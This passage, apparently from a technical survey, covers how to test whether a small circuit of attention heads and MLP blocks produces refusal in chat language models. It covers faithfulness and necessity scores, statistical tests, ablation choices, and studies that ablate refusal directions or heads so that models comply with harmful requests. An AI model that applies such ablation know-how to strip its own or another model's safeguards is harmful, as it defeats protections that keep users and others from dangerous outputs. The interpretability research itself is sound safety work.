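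"Interpretability in the Wild" also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads and the heads that push against the right name. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. Ablating random subsets or whole groups of heads showed that the simpler circuit was much less complete, although the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both. A researcher who compared the two circuits on faithfulness alone would have picked the simpler one and missed the backup heads.

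Their minimality criterion requires that every head $v$ in the circuit matters in at least one situation. For each $v$ there must be some set $K$ of other heads in the circuit for which

$$|m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - m(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. With the two refusal heads, ablating A alone changes nothing, but ablating A after B stops the refusal. A circuit with both heads therefore passes, even though it isn't locally minimal. This makes the criterion compatible with completeness, but it also makes it lenient. Some heads in the Mary and John circuit passed with an effect of only about 1% of the full model's score.

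Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model discards repeated names, repeating the right name should make it more likely to choose the wrong one. When they added a sentence that repeated the right name, such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences and 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. A similar test for refusal would be to use the circuit to predict which harmless prompts the model wrongly refuses.

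### Scoring a circuit with F and N

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) argues that many circuits can reach a given level of faithfulness, but that a circuit that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique. But completeness is hard to test because a circuit has so many subsets to check. Chen and colleagues warn that a small sample of subsets can give an unreliable estimate, so they ablate the whole circuit at once.

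*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* uses two scores that follow this approach. The faithfulness score $F$ is the share of the behaviour that remains when only the circuit is intact, and the necessity score $N$ is the share that is lost when only the circuit is ablated:

$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad N(C) = \frac{m(M) - m(\overline{C})}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

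Here $m(M)$ is the full model's normal score, and $m(\varnothing)$ is its score when every component's activation is replaced with its activation from a run without the behaviour. The circuit-only score $m(C)$ comes from replacing only the activations outside the circuit, and the circuit-ablated score $m(\overline{C})$ comes from replacing only those inside it. The paper counts a circuit as faithful if $F$ is at least 85%, and it doesn't cap $F$ at 100%.

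*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses the same formula for $F$, with average activations as the replacement values. Its completeness score is the share of the behaviour that remains when the circuit is ablated, which is $1 - N$ if the replacement values are the same. Lower scores are better, and a perfect circuit scores 0.

Let $m$ be the model's lean towards refusing, measured as before by the logits of the first word. Suppose $m$ is 6 on the bomb prompt and −4 when every activation comes from the table prompt, so the gap to explain is 10. The table gives invented scores for four candidate circuits.

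| Candidate circuit | Circuit only | Circuit ablated | F | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole mechanism | 5 | −3 | 90% | 90% |
| A bottleneck | −2 | −3 | 20% | 90% |
| One of two routes | 5 | 4 | 90% | 20% |
| The mechanism without its opponents | 8 | −3 | 120% | 90% |

For the bottleneck, $F = (-2 + 4)/10 = 20\%$ and $N = (6 + 3)/10 = 90\%$. Ablating it stops the refusal, but it can't produce a refusal alone. An example would be a few heads that carry "this is about a bomb" to the end of the prompt. The information has to pass through those heads, but later layers outside the circuit turn it into an apology.

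Ablating a circuit is the same as leaving only its complement intact, so $N(C) = 1 - F(\overline{C})$. The bottleneck's complement therefore has an $F$ of only 10%, and neither part can produce the refusal alone, as with an AND gate. In the row for one of two routes, the complement has an $F$ of 80%, so either part can produce most of the refusal alone, as with an OR gate. If every component added a fixed amount to the score, $F$ and $N$ would be equal, so a gap between them is evidence of interaction between the circuit and the rest of the model.

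A high $N$ can also be misleading because a component may be necessary for nearly everything the model does. When Wang and colleagues ablated the MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time, the model still did well on the Mary and John sentences except when they ablated the first one. That layer would probably get a high $N$ for many other behaviours. A researcher who ablates a group of components and sees refusals stop should check whether the model can still answer ordinary questions.

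In the last row, the complement contains components that push towards compliance, and ablating them raises the score above its normal value. An $F$ of 120% is as large an error as an $F$ of 80%. If the researcher averages the scores over prompts before taking the ratio, errors above and below 100% can cancel. A circuit with an $F$ of 200% on half the prompts and 0% on the others would get 100%.

What $m$ measures also matters. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) argues that a faithful circuit should be able to do the task on its own, and reports that circuits from earlier patching-based methods did poorly on this test.

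### Testing a circuit against chance

The full model always scores 100% on both $F$ and $N$, and a large enough random part of it may come close, so a score of 87% is hard to interpret without knowing how well other circuits of the same size do. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) addresses this with five statistical tests. For each test, the researcher states a null hypothesis and computes a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis were true, and rejects the hypothesis if the p-value is below 5%.

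In three of the tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so the circuit passes if the researcher can't reject that hypothesis.

The *equivalence* test counts the inputs on which the circuit scores higher than the full model. If the two are equally good, each should score higher about half the time. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, the null hypothesis is that the circuit's chance of scoring higher is between 40% and 60%. The test ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that is always slightly worse than the model fails, while one whose scores often differ greatly from the model's passes if it scores higher half the time.

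Whether a circuit passes also depends on the number of inputs tested. If it wins on 3 of 10 inputs, the p-value is about 0.44 and it passes. If it wins on 30 of 100, the win rate is the same, but the p-value is about 0.025 and it fails. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

For the *independence* test, the researcher ablates the circuit and checks whether the scores of the rest of the model (the complement) are still related to the full model's scores across inputs. Suppose ablating a refusal circuit makes the model answer every harmful request, but it still leans slightly more towards refusing the bomb request than milder ones, as it did before the ablation. Some of the relevant information has survived outside the circuit, so the circuit fails. To decide whether a relationship is real, Shi and colleagues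 shuffle the full model's scores among the inputs many times and count how often the shuffled scores are more closely related to the complement's scores than the original scores are.

For the *minimality* test, the researcher removes each edge of the circuit in turn and records how much the score changes. To estimate the change expected from an edge that doesn't matter, Shi and colleagues build "inflated" circuits by adding to the candidate a random path from the model's input to its output, with at least one new edge. They then remove a random new edge and record the change. They repeat this 1,000 or 10,000 times to get a distribution of effects for edges that are presumably unnecessary.

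Each edge in the candidate circuit should have a larger effect than 90% of the reference edges. An edge that has a larger effect than only 600 of 1,000 is clearly unnecessary, and one such edge makes the circuit fail. Testing many edges would produce some failures by chance, so the researcher divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of edges tested, which gives 0.1% per edge for a circuit of 50 edges.

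### Beating 96 of 100 random circuits

The other two tests are more flexible. The researcher compares the candidate with random circuits, and can make the test harder by using larger ones. Shi and colleagues build each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it has the required number of edges. The null hypothesis is now that the candidate does no better than the random circuits, and the candidate passes if the researcher rejects that hypothesis.

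In the *sufficiency* test, the candidate has to be more faithful than most random circuits of a chosen size. Shi and colleagues used 100 random circuits, a quantile of 90% and a significance level of 5%. The null hypothesis is that the candidate beats at most 90% of all random circuits of that size. To reject it, the candidate must beat at least 96 of the 100. A candidate that beats exactly 90% of all random circuits would beat at least 90 of the 100 more than half the time, at least 95 with a probability of 5.8%, and at least 96 with a probability of 2.4%.

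A candidate passes the *partial necessity* test if ablating it does more damage than ablating a random circuit in at least 96 of 100 comparisons. The random circuits can come from the candidate's complement or from the whole model. The test is usually harder to pass when they come from the whole model, since they may include parts of the candidate.

Shi and colleagues measure damage as the squared difference between the circuit's score and the model's on each input, averaged over inputs. In this measure, unlike in $F$, errors in opposite directions can't cancel.

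### Results on six circuits

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two were hard-coded. A program called Tracr had compiled a simple algorithm into a transformer, so the right circuit was known in advance. One of these transformers reverses a sequence, and the other computes what proportion of the tokens are the letter x. Researchers had discovered the other four circuits in trained models:

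- an induction circuit in a two-layer model
- a circuit that fills in variable names in the documentation of Python functions (docstrings), in a four-layer model
- the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small
- a greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73

| Circuit | Equivalence (inputs on which the circuit beats the model) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
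|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded (both) | Pass (identical scores) | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Unclear |
| Mary and John | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (0.000) | Fail |

In the paper's text and appendix, a circuit passes a test when the null hypothesis is not rejected, and the p-values in the results table fit that reading. The induction circuit, for example, has a tick for independence and a p-value of 0.669, far too high to reject the null hypothesis. But the table's caption defines a tick as a rejected null hypothesis, which would turn every pass into a failure. The NeurIPS version has the same caption.

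The paper also contradicts itself about the docstring circuit. The main text lists it as minimal, but also reports that removing some of its edges does not reduce faithfulness. The appendix reports that fewer than half of its edges had a significant effect.

All four discovered circuits failed the equivalence test, so none is ideal. However, the greater-than and Mary-and-John circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, and the induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits containing 30%.

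Beating a random circuit that has 90% of the model's edges is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the random circuit can still miss edges the task needs. If a task depends on 50 edges and a random circuit includes each with 90% probability, it includes all 50 only 0.5% of the time. Shi and colleagues therefore also calculated how often a random circuit contains the whole candidate. If the candidate is the mechanism, random circuits should match its faithfulness at about that rate. The induction circuit fitted this prediction better than the docstring circuit, although the two looked similar in the sufficiency test.

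In the partial necessity test, ablating any of the four circuits did significantly more damage than ablating random circuits from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when the random circuits came from the whole model. For the Mary and John and greater-than circuits, ablating just the circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model when activations were replaced with those from a contrast prompt, but not when they were replaced with zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from ablation is not enough to judge a circuit, so a high $N$ for refusal would need support from other tests.

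They also removed edges from the discovered circuits, starting with those that had the smallest effects. They could remove about 50% of the greater-than circuit's edges and about 20% of the Mary and John circuit's edges with little effect on faithfulness. As they removed more edges from the Mary and John circuit, its faithfulness sometimes rose and sometimes fell, partly because some of its heads make the model less likely to give the right name. A published circuit can therefore be much larger than necessary, so its edge count is only an upper limit on the size of the smallest one.

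### Redundant heads fail the ideal tests

If a model has redundant components, there may be no circuit that passes all three ideal tests. In the example with two refusal heads, a circuit with only head A matches the model and has no unnecessary edges, but it fails the independence test because B still produces the refusal after A is ablated. A circuit with both heads passes the independence test but fails the minimality test, because removing an edge from either head changes nothing. Any larger circuit fails for the same reason.

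Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion avoids this conflict because it lets the researcher ablate B before testing A. However, the researcher must search for a suitable set $K$ for each component, and the criterion has no reference distribution to show how large an effect should be. One could combine the two approaches by ablating the suspected backups first and then comparing each edge's effect with the effects of random edges.

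Chat models probably have some redundancy in refusal, since even GPT-2 small has backup heads for copying a name. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name-mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%. So if a refusal circuit fails Shi and colleagues' minimality test, and the edges that fail belong to backups, the failure is weak evidence against the circuit. Failing the sufficiency test would be much more serious, because the circuit would not be clearly better than a random one.

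### A circuit with more than a hundred heads

Many heads can also share a task without being interchangeable. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced how three models of three to four billion parameters learn a new labelling rule from the prompt. For example, the prompt might label sentences about rude waiters "bar" and sentences about pleasant evenings "foo", and the model must then label a new sentence.

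In their account, about twenty "writer" heads store the type of each example sentence at the position of its label. About ninety "reader" heads find the labels whose sentences match the new one and copy them. About two dozen "brake" heads suppress the most recent label. In Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 heads, these groups would make up more than a tenth of all heads.

Gao and Gao report that the heads they name can reproduce the behaviour alone, so the circuit does well on faithfulness, but it does much worse on sparsity. No writer head carries more than 5% of the effect, and the top twenty together carry 64 to 92%. Ablating six of the named writer heads did no more damage than ablating six random heads from the same layers, so those six would not have stood out in a partial necessity test.

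The readers are similar. Gao and Gao measure an answer's margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). No head adds more than 0.2 nats directly, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. Amplifying a few readers could not make up for the loss of the others. Overshoot matters too, because ablating the brakes nearly triples the margin and biases the model towards the most recent label. A researcher who wanted only a high margin would leave the brakes out and get a circuit that makes errors the model doesn't.

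For groups of heads like the writers, Gao and Gao identify the direction in the residual stream that the group writes or reads, and check that it matters more than random directions do, instead of justifying each head. The writers all write along a single direction for each task, so although this part of the circuit contains many heads, its size is one when counted in directions.

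## How should those tests be set up for refusal?

The same refusal circuit can pass or fail these tests depending on how the researcher measures refusal, which runs they compare, what they replace the ablated activations with, and which controls they include.

### Measuring refusal

The simplest measure of refusal uses only the first token of the answer. If $p$ is the total probability of first tokens that typically open a refusal, such as "I", the refusal log-odds are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. They are 0 when $p$ is 50% and rise as a refusal becomes more likely. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, the open chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had mean log-odds of 4.94 on 64 harmful prompts, which corresponds to a $p$ of about 99.3%. Computing the log-odds takes only one pass through the model per prompt, and they show small effects that leave the answer unchanged. They also change smoothly, so gradient-based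 methods like EAP can use them.

But "I" can open "I can help with that" as well as "I cannot", and some refusals come later, like Claude's reply to the disguised bomb question. So the first token can be a poor guide to the full answer. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* reports that ablating 3,000 edges lowered the mean log-odds to −9.7, or a $p$ of about 0.006%, yet the model still refused 20% of harmful prompts in its full answers.

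Matching stock phrases covers more of the answer, though not necessarily all of it. The phrase matcher in *INSEP* (2026), for example, searches the first 150 characters for 23 phrases. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) tested the reliability of such lists on a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before answering. They labelled 50 answers to harmful requests by hand and compared their labels with those from a phrase list and from Llama Guard, a model that classifies content as safe or unsafe. The phrase list correctly identified every compliant answer but only 36% of the refusals. Llama Guard correctly identified 88% of the compliant answers and 84% of the refusals.

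Suppose an ablation makes a model that refused every harmful request comply with all of them. With these error rates, the measured refusal rate would fall from 36% to 0% using the phrase list and from 84% to 12% using Llama Guard. The error rates are rough because the reported accuracies imply only 25 answers of each kind. They could also change during the experiment if the ablation alters the wording of the answers. For example, a list of first-person phrases would miss the impersonal warnings that Gemma 2 9B gave after one ablation.

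Smaller details matter too. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), a study of answers to moral dilemmas, o3 used curly apostrophes, which would have broken the phrase matching in 134 records if the researchers had not converted them. In 28 cases, o1-mini responded to one of the dilemmas as a real crisis and directed the user to mental health services without giving a standard refusal.

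A classifier that reads the full answer avoids some of these errors, but the researcher still has to define refusal. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* counts "I do not have information on X" as declining. It counts a statement that something is illegal or harmful only if the model also makes clear that it won't or can't help. A harm classifier like Llama Guard doesn't measure refusal, since an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. The table shows what three measures would record for five possible answers to the bomb request.

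| Answer | First token | Phrase list | Harm classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" | Refusal | Refusal | Safe |
| "I can help with that", then instructions | Refusal | Compliance | Unsafe |
| Starts to comply, then breaks off and apologises | Compliance | Refusal, if the list covers the whole answer | Depends on what came before the apology |
| A lecture on the dangers, without declining | Compliance | Compliance | Safe |
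| Gibberish | Compliance | Compliance | Unpredictable |

Ablation can make a model write gibberish, because the altered activations may be unlike any that the model normally produces. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) reports this for a recurrent model, RWKV, after the researchers removed the refusal direction from its activations. Gibberish contains no apology, so a phrase list counts it as compliance, and a researcher could conclude that the ablated components produce refusal when they actually keep the whole model working. Harm classifiers don't solve this problem. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) measured the share of harmful prompts that got an answer Llama Guard judged harmful. They avoided this score in the first stage of their search, partly because incoherent answers inflate it.

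*INSEP* has a language model judge whether each response refuses, whether it is coherent, and whether it makes a direct attempt at the request, with a yes or no for each. A separate model scores harm. An ablation has removed refusal only if the refusal score falls while the coherence and direct-attempt scores stay high.

The researcher must also decide how many answers to collect per prompt. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) uses 25, five from each of five separate chains of reasoning. It counts a prompt as consistently refused only if at least 80% of the answers score below 0.2 for harmfulness, and it discards prompts with mixed results. For reasoning models, results also depend on whether the reasoning can change. Yang and colleagues intervened on the refusal direction in a model that had refused all 100 test requests. The model complied with 39% of them when it kept its original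 reasoning, but with 94% when it wrote new reasoning during the intervention.

### Choosing the contrast

A component that does the same thing in the normal run and the contrasting run can't affect $F$ or $N$, so the choice of contrast limits what the circuit can contain.

The tokens in the bomb and table prompts line up, so the researcher can replace the activations at "bomb" with those at "table". The comparison then leaves out grammar and sentence structure, but it also leaves out the fact that a user is talking to an assistant. Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to need that information to refuse, but a circuit found this way would probably not include it. The circuit would also explain only one refusal. Building pairs for a wide range of requests takes a lot of work, which Seth and colleagues describe as the main practical obstacle to studying circuits outside a few standard tasks.

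Researchers can instead compare varied collections of harmful and harmless prompts, which makes the results more likely to apply to refusals in general. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* takes its harmful requests from four datasets and its harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions. Because the prompts differ in length and wording, most token positions no longer line up, so researchers typically compare activations at the template tokens that follow every request. Any other difference between the collections also becomes part of the comparison. If the harmful prompts were more often about computers, for example, components that respond to computing could appear to be refusal components.

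The third option is to run the same harmful prompt twice, once normally and once with the refusal direction removed. This contrast produced the 699-edge circuit. It controls for the prompt, but it assumes that the direction matters and finds what restores it. Suppose an early head recognises "bomb" and neither reads nor writes along the refusal direction. Its output is the same in both runs, so the circuit will leave it out, even if the model couldn't recognise the request without it.

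The choice of what to change can greatly affect a circuit's size. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* also covers sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When the researchers changed only the model's activation along a sycophancy direction, a connected circuit of 16,451 edges was enough to restore the behavior. When they changed the model's instructions instead, a circuit of 200,000 edges reached an $F$ of only 83%. The paper warns against comparing edge counts across different targets, so the gap is only a rough indication.

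### Six choices about ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation experiment. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices.

| Choice | Options | Effect on known circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads, neurons or features | Not varied in their experiments |
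| Type of component | Whole nodes, single edges, or complete paths from input to output | Ablating edges gave the Mary and John circuit much higher scores than ablating nodes |
| Replacement value | Zeros, random noise, averages, or activations from another prompt | Activations from another prompt usually gave lower scores than averages |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those that the circuit leaves out | Ablating all positions lowered the score of the Mary and John circuit |
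| Direction | Remove the behaviour from a normal run, or restore it in a contrasting run | Changes what the score measures |
| Set | The circuit or its complement | Changes what the score measures |

The original 87% score for the Mary and John circuit came from ablating nodes at specific token positions, replacing their values with averages. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the median score was well over 100%. Ablating edges also best matched the original hypothesis, which specified edges. They argue that different ablation choices might have led Wang and colleagues to a different circuit, and so to a different explanation of how the model does the task.

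The replacement value has the clearest implications for refusal. In one of their examples, a model has to name which of three sports an athlete plays. With activations from a prompt about another athlete, the published circuit got 0% right, compared with 33% for guessing. The replacement activations carried information about the wrong sport, and the circuit couldn't overcome it. Similarly, activations from the table prompt remove the signal to refuse and also carry information that favours a helpful answer, so the circuit has to produce a refusal despite activations that favour answering in the rest of the model.

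Replacing activations with zeros creates a different problem, because it also removes information that is the same for every prompt. In the hard-coded transformer that counts x's, which Miller and colleagues also studied, one edge carries only the positions of the tokens. Activations from another prompt preserve this information, so the circuit needs the edge only when the ablation uses zeros. When they scored three discovery methods against the circuit for the matching kind of ablation, all three recovered it perfectly. For refusal, zeros would probably force the circuit to include components that recognise a conversation with an assistant, while activations from another chat prompt would not.

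The stricter test is to run the bomb prompt and replace all activations outside the circuit, so that the bomb signal can travel only through the circuit. If the researcher instead runs the table prompt and patches in the circuit's activations from the bomb prompt, the signal can also spread through later components outside the circuit.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a faithfulness score favours the worse of two circuits of the same size. They made variants of published circuits by swapping some edges for others, scored each variant on 100 prompts, and used another 100 to check how often it gave the same answer as the full model. On the greater-than task, the score favoured the worse variant in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement activations came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. But when one of the pair was the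 published Mary and John circuit, the error rate was 3.9% with zeros and 33.9% with averages.

The check on the second set of prompts also replaced activations with ones from other prompts, so some of these errors arise only because circuits rank differently under different kinds of ablation. But when Geng and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both steps and compared circuits from four discovery methods, the score still favoured the worse circuit in 13 to 24% of pairs.

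### Averages and unstable ratios

$F$ is a ratio, so it becomes unstable when the two runs are almost equally likely to produce a refusal. For example, if a borderline request raises the refusal score by only 0.2 over the contrasting run, a circuit that misses the correct score by 1 would get an $F$ of 600% or −400%, depending on the direction of the error.

Miller and colleagues found outliers of tens of thousands of percent on individual Mary and John sentences. Wang and colleagues averaged the scores before taking the ratio, and taking the ratio for each sentence before averaging gives a much higher figure. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes a circuit whose error was 0.267 with 31 edges but rose to about 80 as the researchers added more. It attributes most bad scores on single prompts to how the score interacts with the distribution of edge effects, rather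 than to missing edges. A refusal study should therefore report the raw scores for each prompt as well as the ratio.

### Controls

A candidate should clearly outperform random circuits of the same size, but this test can be too easy to pass. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges, and every circuit beat all 100. Random edges often don't form a complete path from the prompt to the answer, so the random circuits should match the candidate's connectivity as well as its size. The test also needs many random circuits, because a candidate that was just another random circuit would beat three others 25% of the time but 100 others only about 1% of the time.

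Testing the complement can reveal parts of the mechanism that the candidate leaves out. In each of four open models, Siu and colleagues found a set of attention and MLP blocks for which removing the refusal direction from the blocks' outputs reproduced 88 to 101% of the effect of removing it from the residual stream. They then intervened only on the other blocks. Two of the models gave harmful answers to 1.6% and 3.3% of the harmful prompts, but Mistral Small 3.2 did so for 17.8% and Qwen3-4B for 34.6%, so the selected blocks in these last two models were probably not the whole mechanism.

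The tests should include harmless prompts, because a circuit that makes the model refuse everything would get an excellent $F$ on harmful prompts. With only the circuit intact, the model should still answer requests like "how to kill the lights in my room".

Tests of general ability show whether an intervention has damaged the model. For Phi-4-mini, removing the refusal direction from every earlier block lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points on MMLU (exam questions) and by 28 on GSM8K (school maths problems). Siu and colleagues found that intervening on just part of the output of the selected blocks lowered accuracy by at most 2 points on either test, so most of the damage from the broader intervention was not needed to change refusal. The ability tests should also avoid topics that trigger refusals. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, removing the direction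 consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which has questions about stereotypes and conspiracy theories, while most other scores hardly changed.

If an ablation has no effect, the component may be unimportant, or the code may not have replaced anything. Two checks can rule out most such coding errors. Replacing every activation with its own value should leave the output unchanged, and replacing every activation with its value from the table run should exactly reproduce that run's output.

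Researchers should use separate sets of prompts to find a circuit, choose its size and test it. Suppose 20 candidate circuits each preserve refusal on 80% of prompts, and a researcher tests them all on the same 64 prompts. If the candidates' errors are independent, the best one will appear to preserve refusal on about 89% by chance. Testing it on new prompts would bring the estimate back to about 80%. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* divides 748 questions into five sets for this reason. Siu and colleagues also separated their prompts, but chose each model's layer on the full test set, so their results may be slightly too favourable.

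The test should include new prompts and different kinds of prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests circuits from one version of a task on other versions. It also shows that the discovery method can cause a poor result. Of 59 circuits that EAP found, 17 had an $F$ below 30% even on the version of the task they came from. A failed search with EAP is therefore weak evidence that no small refusal circuit exists.

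### What 64 prompts can show

Suppose the ablated model refuses none of 64 harmful prompts. If its true refusal rate is $r$, the probability of this result is $(1-r)^{64}$. Setting this probability to 5% gives $r \approx 4.6\%$, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, so the model could still refuse about one harmful request in 22. Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence level would take 299 prompts with no refusals.

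Testing each edge is harder because the multiple-testing correction in Shi and colleagues' minimality test would lower the significance level for each edge of a 699-edge circuit to about 0.00007.

Suppose that removing an edge turns $k$ refusals into compliant answers and never does the reverse. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability that all $k$ would go this way is $2^{-k}$. Five changed answers are enough at the 5% level, but the corrected level requires 14 out of 64. Few of the circuit's 699 edges are likely to change that many answers, so the test would miss many edges that contribute a little. Log-odds are more sensitive, so they are useful here despite their limitations.

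Removing edges one at a time can only show that a circuit is locally minimal, so a stronger claim requires removing edges together. The 699 edges form 243,951 pairs, and testing every pair on 64 prompts would take about 15.6 million runs. The significance level, corrected for the number of pairs, would be about 0.0000002, and removing a pair would have to change 23 answers to meet it. There are also about 56.7 million groups of three edges.

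### Results for and against a minimal refusal circuit

The last two rows of this checklist concern minimality. The others concern whether the candidate is a refusal circuit at all.

| Test | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Leave only the circuit intact, harmful prompts | The full answers are refusals at about the normal rate | The log-odds recover but the answers comply or are incoherent |
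| Leave only the circuit intact, harmless prompts | The model still answers | The model refuses these too |
| Ablate the circuit | The model gives coherent, direct answers to harmful prompts and keeps its general abilities | Many refusals survive, or the model produces gibberish |
| Compare with random circuits of equal size and connectivity | None of 100 comes close | Several do about as well |
| Change the contrast or the replacement values | $F$ and $N$ stay high | The scores are high for only one combination |
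| Use new prompts, including disguised requests | The results hold | The circuit works only on prompts like those used to find it |
| Remove single elements, with suspected backups ablated | Each removal weakens refusal by more than removing a random edge does | Many removals have no detectable effect, even with enough prompts |
| Remove groups of elements | Every smaller circuit tested is unfaithful | A smaller circuit passes the same tests |

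## Do a few attention heads produce refusal?

Attention heads are a natural place to look for a small refusal circuit. They move information from words such as "bomb" to the end of the prompt, where the model starts its answer. Many open chat models have about a thousand heads or fewer, so researchers can test them one by one. They have tested whether a few heads can make a model refuse a harmless request and whether ablating a few heads stops it from refusing a harmful one. The results often conflict, even for the same model.

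### Six heads in Llama 2

In 2023, Andy Arditi and Oscar Obeso looked for the attention heads that produce refusal in Llama-2-7b-chat, an open Meta model that has 1,024 heads. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions that all began "Tell me how to make a" and ended with an object, such as a bomb or a pie. Their refusal score was the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". This score cleanly separated the harmful instructions from the harmless ones.

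Arditi and Obeso ran the model on harmless instructions and patched in activations from harmful ones, starting with the whole residual stream at one layer and position at a time. As expected, patching had a large effect at the instruction's object in the early layers, where it replaces "pie" with "bomb", and at the last position in the late layers, where the model has nearly finished computing its output. Surprisingly, patching also had an effect at one of the fixed template tokens after the instruction, in the early and middle layers. When they patched only there, the model refused but still treated the request as being about a pie. The patched activations seemed to encode that the request was harmful, but not the request itself.

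Most of this signal came from attention. Arditi and Obeso selected the six heads (0.6% of the model's heads) whose individual effects on the score exceeded a cut-off. Patching only these heads made the model weakly refuse harmless requests, and doubling their contributions made it refuse clearly. The model declined to explain how to make a pie, saying that such food could promote unhealthy eating. Patching was then turned off, but when the user objected that pies are harmless, the model still declined to help with a high-calorie pie and offered tips for a healthy one.

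The doubling weakens the case that six heads are enough, because it makes their signal stronger than the one the model produces on harmful requests. The rest of the model also ran normally, so later layers could turn the heads' signal into an apology. The experiment shows that the heads can trigger a refusal, but it is a less demanding test than the faithfulness score $F$, which requires the heads to produce the refusal while everything else has uninformative values.

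Arditi and Obeso also tried suppressing the same heads during harmful requests, and the model still refused strongly. They concluded that the six heads appeared sufficient but not necessary to induce refusal, and that other pathways must also trigger it. An OR gate would give the same pair of results. For this reason, and because they had studied only one prompt format and one reason for refusing (a dangerous object), they presented the work as preliminary and not as the full circuit. Four heads did turn up with every prompt template they tried, which shows some stability across formats.

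### Eight heads in Gemma 2B

In *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, Tan looked for the whole circuit in a smaller Google model with 18 layers of eight heads each. The write-up was his application to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and has not been peer reviewed. It is undated but cites papers from June 2024, so he must have finished it then or later.

Tan used three pairs of instructions, with a one-word difference within each pair. They were requests for a manual on how to assemble a bomb or a table, a plan to start a gang or a business, and a website selling drugs or clothes. Gemma's refusals usually start with "I", so his refusal score was the logit of "I" minus the average of all the other logits. The score was about 25 on the harmful prompts and 18 on the harmless ones, a gap of about 7 to explain.

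He first patched the residual stream and found that the signal moves. Up to about the sixth layer, patching had an effect only at the changed word, and after the twelfth, only at the last position. In between, the effect gradually shifted from one to the other.

Tan then divided the layers into early, middle and late groups of six and patched all the attention blocks or all the MLP blocks of a group at once, at either the changed word or the last position. This gave 12 experiments. In each, he ran the model on the harmful prompts with activations from the harmless ones, and he counted a group as necessary if this closed at least half of the gap. Four groups passed:

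- the early MLP blocks at the changed word, which probably add information about what the word means
- the middle attention blocks at the last position, which fetch that information
- the middle MLP blocks at the last position, which add to the refusal signal
- the late MLP blocks at the last position, which help turn the signal into the first word of the answer

Attention was therefore necessary only in the middle layers, and three of the four necessary groups were MLP groups.

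To find out which of the 48 middle heads mattered, Tan sorted them by what they attended to. He treated some as inactive because they attended mostly to the token that marks the start of the text, which contains nothing about the request. Five "diagonal" heads attended from each token to the one before it. Eight "direct" heads attended from the last token to the changed word.

Replacing the activations of the eight direct heads on the harmful prompts closed 90% of the gap, and the model no longer refused any of the three. But the bomb manual listed wood, bolts and nuts, the gang plan opened with a definition of "gang", and the drugs website was for a pharmacy. In the bomb case, at least, the patch may have made the model treat the request as one about a table. Heads that carry the subject of a request to the end of the prompt would score highly on this test even if the decision to refuse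 were made elsewhere. However, Tan found that the direct heads write more of the refusal direction than the other heads do, so they probably contribute more than the subject.

Patching the other way, from harmful to harmless prompts, recovered 70% of the gap. That would put the score at about 23, much closer to its value for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, yet the model refused only one of the three requests, the one about the table. Patching the direct and diagonal heads together had little effect, so the diagonal heads seem to work against the direct ones. Adding five heads to a fairly good set of eight removed most of its effect, so faithfulness isn't monotonic here.

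### Why Tan called the result negative

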